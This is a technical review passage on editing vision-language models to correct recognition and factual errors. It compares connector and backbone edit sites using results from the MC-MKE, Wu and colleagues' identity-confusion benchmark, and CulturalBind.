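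### What each correction should change

The model in the earlier example places the pictured Space Needle in Toronto, either because it mistook the tower for the CN Tower or because it recalled the wrong city. The table shows what a perfect correction would do in each case. Where a cell has a single entry, the answer should not change.

| Question | If the identity was wrong | If the city was wrong |
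|---|---|---|
| Photograph: "Which city is this building in?" | Toronto → Seattle | Toronto → Seattle |
| Photograph: "What is this building called?" | CN Tower → Space Needle | Space Needle |
| Photograph: "When did this building open?" | 1976 → 1962 | 1962 |
| No picture: "Which city is the Space Needle in?" | Seattle | Toronto → Seattle |
| No picture: "Which city is the CN Tower in?" | Toronto | Toronto |
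| Photograph of the CN Tower: "What is this building called?" | CN Tower | CN Tower |

The answer to the first question changes in the same way in both columns, so it can't show which correction an edit has made. A visual-side edit leaves the two text-only answers unchanged, which is right for a wrong identity but not for a wrong city. A backbone edit can change all six answers, so the editor has to protect the ones that should stay the same. If the editor works only from the photograph, it may also fail to correct the answer to the text-only question about the Space Needle, which is the decoupling failure that Fu and colleagues describe.

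### Identity edits and fact edits in MC-MKE

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built the *MC-MKE* benchmark around this distinction. They took facts from a text-editing dataset, found photographs of the subjects, and kept a fact only if LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2 all answered three questions correctly: one asking what the picture shows, one asking for the fact with the subject named, and one asking for the fact with the subject pictured. The edits replace a correct answer with a false one, so it is known in advance which part of the knowledge needs changing.

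The benchmark has three kinds of edit. Each comes with a consistency question, which tests whether the change carries over to a related question.

- An identity edit gives a photograph a new name, for example *The Pilgrim's Progress* for a pictured book. The consistency question asks which language the book in the picture was written in, and the right answer is now English.
- A fact edit changes a fact about something named in words, for example that *Invisible Man* was written in Sanskrit. The consistency question shows the book without naming it.
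- A picture-fact edit makes the same change through the photograph and adds a reason, such as a change in the book's official language. The reason signals that the fact has changed and the book's identity has not. The consistency question names the book.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned either the connector, which they label "Vision", or the last backbone layer, with 16 steps and the same learning rate for both. They also applied MEND to each side on two of the models. They didn't edit an image encoder. The table shows exact-match consistency as a percentage, with locality in brackets.

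| Model and editor | Identity, connector | Identity, backbone | Fact, connector | Fact, backbone | Picture-fact, connector | Picture-fact, backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, fine-tuning | 38.1 (0.3) | 9.1 (0.0) | 87.6 (4.2) | 90.4 (4.0) | 76.4 (2.8) | 86.5 (4.9) |
| InstructBLIP, MEND | 18.4 (93.2) | 9.5 (53.2) | 3.9 (95.0) | 55.9 (79.3) | 5.5 (85.9) | 50.5 (64.8) |
| MiniGPT-v2, fine-tuning | 16.7 (66.4) | 8.7 (0.6) | 31.7 (24.8) | 91.2 (2.0) | 24.1 (73.7) | 84.3 (2.0) |
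| MiniGPT-v2, MEND | 11.4 (56.7) | 4.5 (67.3) | 2.7 (93.5) | 3.3 (77.0) | 2.1 (76.0) | 6.7 (67.3) |
| LLaVA-OV, fine-tuning | 43.6 (83.2) | 10.6 (0.8) | 12.0 (67.9) | 98.8 (2.8) | 5.0 (85.1) | 98.9 (2.8) |

The component that matches the error has the higher consistency in all 15 comparisons, counting the backbone as the match for both kinds of fact edit. But the high backbone scores for facts are much weaker evidence than they look, because the right answer to the consistency question after a fact edit is the same word the editor trained the model to produce. A model that answered "Sanskrit" to everything would score 100. Fine-tuning the last layer came close to producing such a model, since it changed at least 95 per cent of the answers to unrelated questions. Zhang and colleagues warn that high consistency with low locality may come from overfitting.

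A gate such as SERAC's classifier can hide the problem by keeping locality high. SERAC's locality on fact edits is about 90 per cent, but its consistency is identical to that of backbone fine-tuning because its second model is here a copy with a fine-tuned backbone.

MEND on InstructBLIP gives better evidence for editing facts in the backbone, where the edit had a consistency of 55.9 per cent and a locality of 79.3 per cent. The connector edit's consistency of 3.9 per cent is weak evidence about where to edit facts, because that edit usually failed on its own input. Its reliability was 13.6 per cent, against 66.5 per cent for the backbone edit.

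For the fact edits, Zhang and colleagues paired every text question with a black image to keep the input format uniform. The connector therefore has an image to process even when the question only names a book, and fine-tuning it gave the new answer in 92 to 100 per cent of cases. On LLaVA-OV, only 12.0 per cent of these changes carried over to a photograph of the book, apparently because the connector had learned to associate the black image with the new answer, such as "Sanskrit".

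The identity edits are the most informative because the model can't answer the follow-up questions by repeating the trained answer. For example, "*The Pilgrim's Progress*" is the wrong reply to a question about the book's language. Fine-tuning the connector produced correct follow-up answers 38.1 per cent of the time on InstructBLIP and 43.6 per cent on LLaVA-OV, about four times the figures for the backbone. Most of the follow-up answers were still wrong, and on InstructBLIP the connector edit also changed almost every answer about other pictures.

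The result for MiniGPT-v2 is less certain. MEND's connector edits had a reliability of 7.6 per cent but a consistency of 11.4, so at least some of the correct follow-up answers probably didn't result from a successful edit. In the first version of the paper, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported no advantage for the connector on this model. Fine-tuning scored 10.79 per cent in the connector and 10.80 in the backbone, while MEND scored 6.81 and 11.74. In the published version, MEND scores higher in the connector than in the backbone. The researchers also note there that MEND is very sensitive to its settings, especially when the edited module is small, like MiniGPT-v2's single-layer connector.

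### A new name for the old identity

A backbone edit can make the model give the right name without correcting its visual recognition. *Visual-Oriented Fine-Grained Knowledge Editing for MultiModal Large Language Models* (2024) points out that an editor can pass coarse tests by changing only the language model so that it says "kite" instead of "bird". Wu and colleagues looked for the damage such an edit causes.

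They start with a picture that the model links to an entity e, and train the model to name another entity, e\*. Let q be a text-only question about the identity of e. The edit has caused entity identity confusion if

M(q; θ) = e but M(q; θ′) = e\*

If a model mistook a photograph of the Space Needle for the CN Tower, the editor would teach it that the photograph shows the Space Needle. The edited model would then say "the Space Needle" when asked, without a picture, which building the CN Tower is.

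Wu and colleagues attribute this to a false link between the two entities, in which the model still recognizes the old entity in the picture, then follows the new link to the trained name. To check, they added two tests that use the picture but don't ask for a name. The first measures whether the old binding persists, scored by how often the model chooses the old entity's answer to a multiple-choice question. For example, after an edit that renames a photograph of Jack Webb as Joseph Cotten, the model must say whether the man is best known for playing (A) Joe Friday or (B) Holly Martins. The second measures whether the new binding generalizes, using open questions about the new entity, such as where the person in the picture died.

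If the edit replaced the binding, the old-binding score should fall and the new-binding score should rise, with no increase in confusion. If the edit only changed the name, confusion should rise and the other two scores should stay roughly the same. The table gives the results by edit site, in per cent. MEND's Q-Former results for MiniGPT-4 are missing because the paper's main table repeats the fine-tuning row in their place.

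| Model | Edit | Reliability | Multimodal locality | Confusion | Old binding | New binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 32.4 | 100.0 | 26.1 | 92.2 | 40.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Fine-tuning, connector | 99.9 | 18.8 | 26.1 | 51.2 | 54.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Fine-tuning, layer 5 | 99.5 | 38.7 | 45.1 | 68.8 | 53.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Fine-tuning, layer 31 | 99.4 | 24.3 | 99.1 | 72.3 | 33.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | MEND, connector | 70.7 | 48.1 | 26.1 | 87.6 | 54.3 |
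| LLaVA-1.5 | MEND, layers 15–17 | 98.6 | 97.2 | 59.7 | 92.6 | 43.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | MEND, layers 29–31 | 99.0 | 86.8 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 38.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | None | 29.4 | 100.0 | 31.8 | 73.0 | 38.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Fine-tuning, Q-Former | 100.0 | 19.8 | 31.8 | 65.5 | 39.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Fine-tuning, layer 10 | 82.2 | 60.6 | 42.3 | 76.2 | 46.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Fine-tuning, layer 31 | 100.0 | 47.1 | 69.7 | 51.0 | 38.9 |
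| MiniGPT-4 | MEND, layers 1–3 | 87.2 | 76.9 | 42.9 | 72.0 | 42.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | MEND, layers 29–31 | 99.4 | 85.5 | 94.2 | 76.9 | 37.6 |

An unedited model scores well above zero on confusion partly because the test counts matching tokens. For example, one edit changes County Tipperary to County Waterford, and both names contain the word "County".

MEND in the last layers of LLaVA fits the change-of-name account best. The edited model gives the new name 99 per cent of the time, but it chooses the old entity's answer as often as before and is slightly worse at questions about the new entity. The connector edits didn't raise confusion, but the model's architecture guarantees that result. The evidence that they did more than avoid confusion is the rise in LLaVA's new-binding score from 40.4 to about 54.

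That rise doesn't appear on every model. Fine-tuning MiniGPT-4's Q-Former changed the new-binding score by little more than a point. Editing mPLUG-Owl2's encoder did raise the score, from 43.8 to 52.3, and lowered the old-binding score from 84.7 to 29.4. Editing the last MLP in Qwen-VL's encoder lowered the old-binding score from 72.6 to 35.0, but the new-binding score only moved from 31.7 to 32.1. Since the same edit changed 96 per cent of the answers on the multimodal locality test, damaged picture features are at least as likely an explanation for the lower old-binding score as a corrected identity.

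The old-binding test can't rule out such damage, because the old entity's answer is always option A. A model that guesses between the two letters would score about 50, close to the 51.2 of LLaVA's connector edit. Swapping the options in half of the questions would help distinguish guessing from a partly replaced binding.

High confusion may not require a link between two entities either. The edit question in the Jack Webb example is "Who is the actor featured in this image?" and the confusion question is "Who is the actor Jack Webb?" An edit to the last layer acts where the model produces its answer, so it might produce "Joseph Cotten" for any question that begins "Who is the actor". Fang and colleagues found this kind of leakage when they fine-tuned the last layer to change one book's author and the model then gave the new author for other books too. Asking about a third actor would separate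 the two explanations, but Wu and colleagues report no such control. Under either explanation, the edit only makes it look as if the model's recognition was corrected, so this objection to judging a site by reliability alone is well supported.

### Recognition that continues inside the backbone

Moving the edit to an earlier backbone layer also reduced confusion. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA at different depths, confusion rose slowly as the edit moved through the first few layers, rose faster in the middle layers, and reached nearly 100 per cent in the deepest. They infer that an edit made before the model recognizes an entity changes the binding, while a later edit changes how the model uses the entity it has recognized.

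The curve alone doesn't establish this. In early layers, a photograph and a name produce very different states, so a weight change trained on the photograph should have less effect on a text-only question, regardless of what those layers do. Near the output, both questions lead to similar states because the model is about to write a name. So confusion would rise with depth even if recognition were not involved.

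The new-binding scores are better evidence. Fine-tuning layer 5 of LLaVA gave a score of 53.4 per cent, almost as high as the connector's, and changed fewer answers about other pictures. On MiniGPT-4, layer 10 scored 46.3 per cent against the Q-Former's 39.5, although its reliability was only 82.2. These are single layers in two older models, and the two MiniGPT-4 edits used different numbers of steps, but the scores show that a visual-side edit isn't always the better way to correct an identity. Cohen and colleagues' experiments support this, since replacing LLaVA's visual tokens at about layer 20 could still change the name it gave. If the backbone is still processing what the picture shows at that depth, an identity error can also arise there and be corrected there.

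An early backbone edit does some damage to text-only answers. Confusion was still 45.1 per cent after the layer 5 edit, compared with 26.1 after the connector edit. Low confusion doesn't guarantee a new binding. Using MEND in layers 15 to 17 of LLaVA cut confusion to 59.7 per cent, compared with 97.2 when it was used in the last layers, and left nearly all answers about other pictures unchanged, but the old-binding score stayed at 92.6.

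In-context editing, which leaves the encoder, connector and backbone unchanged, was often the best way to give the model a usable new identity. Its new-binding score was 63.2 per cent on LLaVA, 55.5 on Qwen-VL and 64.8 on mPLUG-Owl2, the highest of any editor on each. In MC-MKE, its consistency after identity edits was 49.1 per cent on InstructBLIP and 60.6 on MiniGPT-v2, also higher than every connector and backbone edit. This is probably because the prompt contains the new name as text, whereas a connector edit must convey the identity through visual tokens. In-context editing still had a confusion rate of 57 to 68 per cent across the four models in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

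### Real recognition errors in CulturalBind

Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, tested edits on mistakes that newer models actually make. Their benchmark, CulturalBind, has 3,216 pictures of 1,090 foods, instruments, festivals and other cultural concepts. They edited only concepts that a model had failed to recognize, such as the nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument. These failures are wrong identities, so under the rule the visual side should be the better site.

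They fine-tuned either the connector or the output matrix of the last backbone layer's MLP. Each cell gives the connector result before the slash and the backbone result after it, in per cent.

| Model | Reliability | Image generality | Multimodal locality | Facts about the pictured object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 98.5 / 100.0 | 25.1 / 63.4 | 77.7 / 84.2 | 16.0 / 14.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98.7 / 100.0 | 22.6 / 70.3 | 78.2 / 84.4 | 20.6 / 15.6 |
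| Gemma 3 12B | 99.4 / 100.0 | 22.5 / 62.4 | 73.2 / 82.7 | 20.7 / 17.4 |

After the connector edit, the models could name the nadaswaram in one photograph but mostly failed on another nadaswaram. Module size doesn't explain this on Qwen3-VL-4B, where the connector and the backbone matrix have similar numbers of trainable weights (27 million and 25 million). Gemma's connector has only 4.4 million, compared with 59 million in its backbone matrix, but the connector's image generality is about the same as the Qwen connectors'.

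This seems to contradict the image generality of 96.4 per cent that Wu and colleagues measured for LLaVA's connector. The test pictures explain at least part of the difference. Two photographs of one actor usually have more in common than photographs of two instruments from different makers. Nikandrou and colleagues found an average cosine similarity between each edited picture and its test picture of 0.76 in CulturalBind and 0.85 in VLKEB, the dataset from which Wu and colleagues built their benchmark. A connector edit should carry over less well when the pictures are less similar. Wu and colleagues' token scoring is also more lenient.

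An edit may also depend on the background rather than the object. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* tested this by correcting a model's judgements of whether birds were land or water birds, then showing it other pictures of the same species. After 500 edits with LiveEdit, the model was right about 96.2 per cent of land birds against a land background but only 67.7 per cent of those against water. The paper didn't compare edit sites. An edit about the Space Needle could have the same weakness if the model had learned to respond to the Seattle skyline.

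The last column of the table comes from questions about the edited photograph, such as "In which region is this wind instrument commonly played at weddings?" The connector leads by two to five points, as the rule predicts, but correcting the name at either site rarely led to correct facts. Of 1,305 sampled answers compared before and after editing, 98 changed from wrong to right and 75 from right to wrong.

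Nikandrou and colleagues suggest that editing late layers may correct the name too late for the model to recall the facts. That can't be the whole explanation, because editing the connector, which comes before every backbone layer, worked only slightly better. The models may not know many of the facts. CulturalBind also includes questions about an object's appearance that don't show the object. A connector edit can't affect those answers, so its score is in effect that of the unedited model: 15.7 per cent on the smaller Qwen, 21.3 on the larger one and 22.0 on Gemma. Over all the concepts in the benchmark, the same unedited models scored 39.5, 46.7 and 50.6 per cent on such questions. If the scoring was the same, the models know much less about the objects they fail to recognize, and correcting the name could not supply the missing facts.

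### When the cause of the error is unknown

The rule requires a diagnosis before the edit. The first version of *MC-MKE* shows what can happen without one. A model mistakes the footballer Lionel Messi in a photograph for another player, Alexis Mac Allister, and so says that the man in the photograph plays for Liverpool. Teaching the model that Mac Allister plays for Inter Miami would correct that answer, but it would also replace a true fact about Mac Allister with a false one. In the tower example, the equivalent would be teaching the model that the CN Tower is in Seattle.

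Sometimes a correction is ambiguous. If a user says only that the pictured building is in Seattle, an identity edit has no definite target, because many buildings are in Seattle. MC-MKE avoids this by attaching a reason to each picture-fact edit and treating them all as changes of fact. Wu and colleagues specify the new identity in every edit. So neither benchmark tests how well anyone could apply the rule to an unexplained mistake. They also can't show whether a wrong name comes from a later stage or from poor encoder features, which Panos and colleagues improved by updating the encoder.

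CulturalBind partly separates recognition errors from factual ones. Nikandrou and colleagues asked factual questions with the picture present, once with the object's name and once with a phrase such as "this wind instrument". Naming the object raised accuracy from 23.9 to 34.5 per cent on Qwen3-VL-4B, from 24.3 to 39.7 on Qwen3-VL-8B and from 26.8 to 45.2 on Gemma 3 12B. The models lost that accuracy because they failed to recognize the object or failed to use that recognition. But accuracy stayed below 50 per cent even with the name, so many of the facts were also missing or wrong. When a model neither recognizes an object nor knows the fact, editing one site according to the rule leaves the other error in place.
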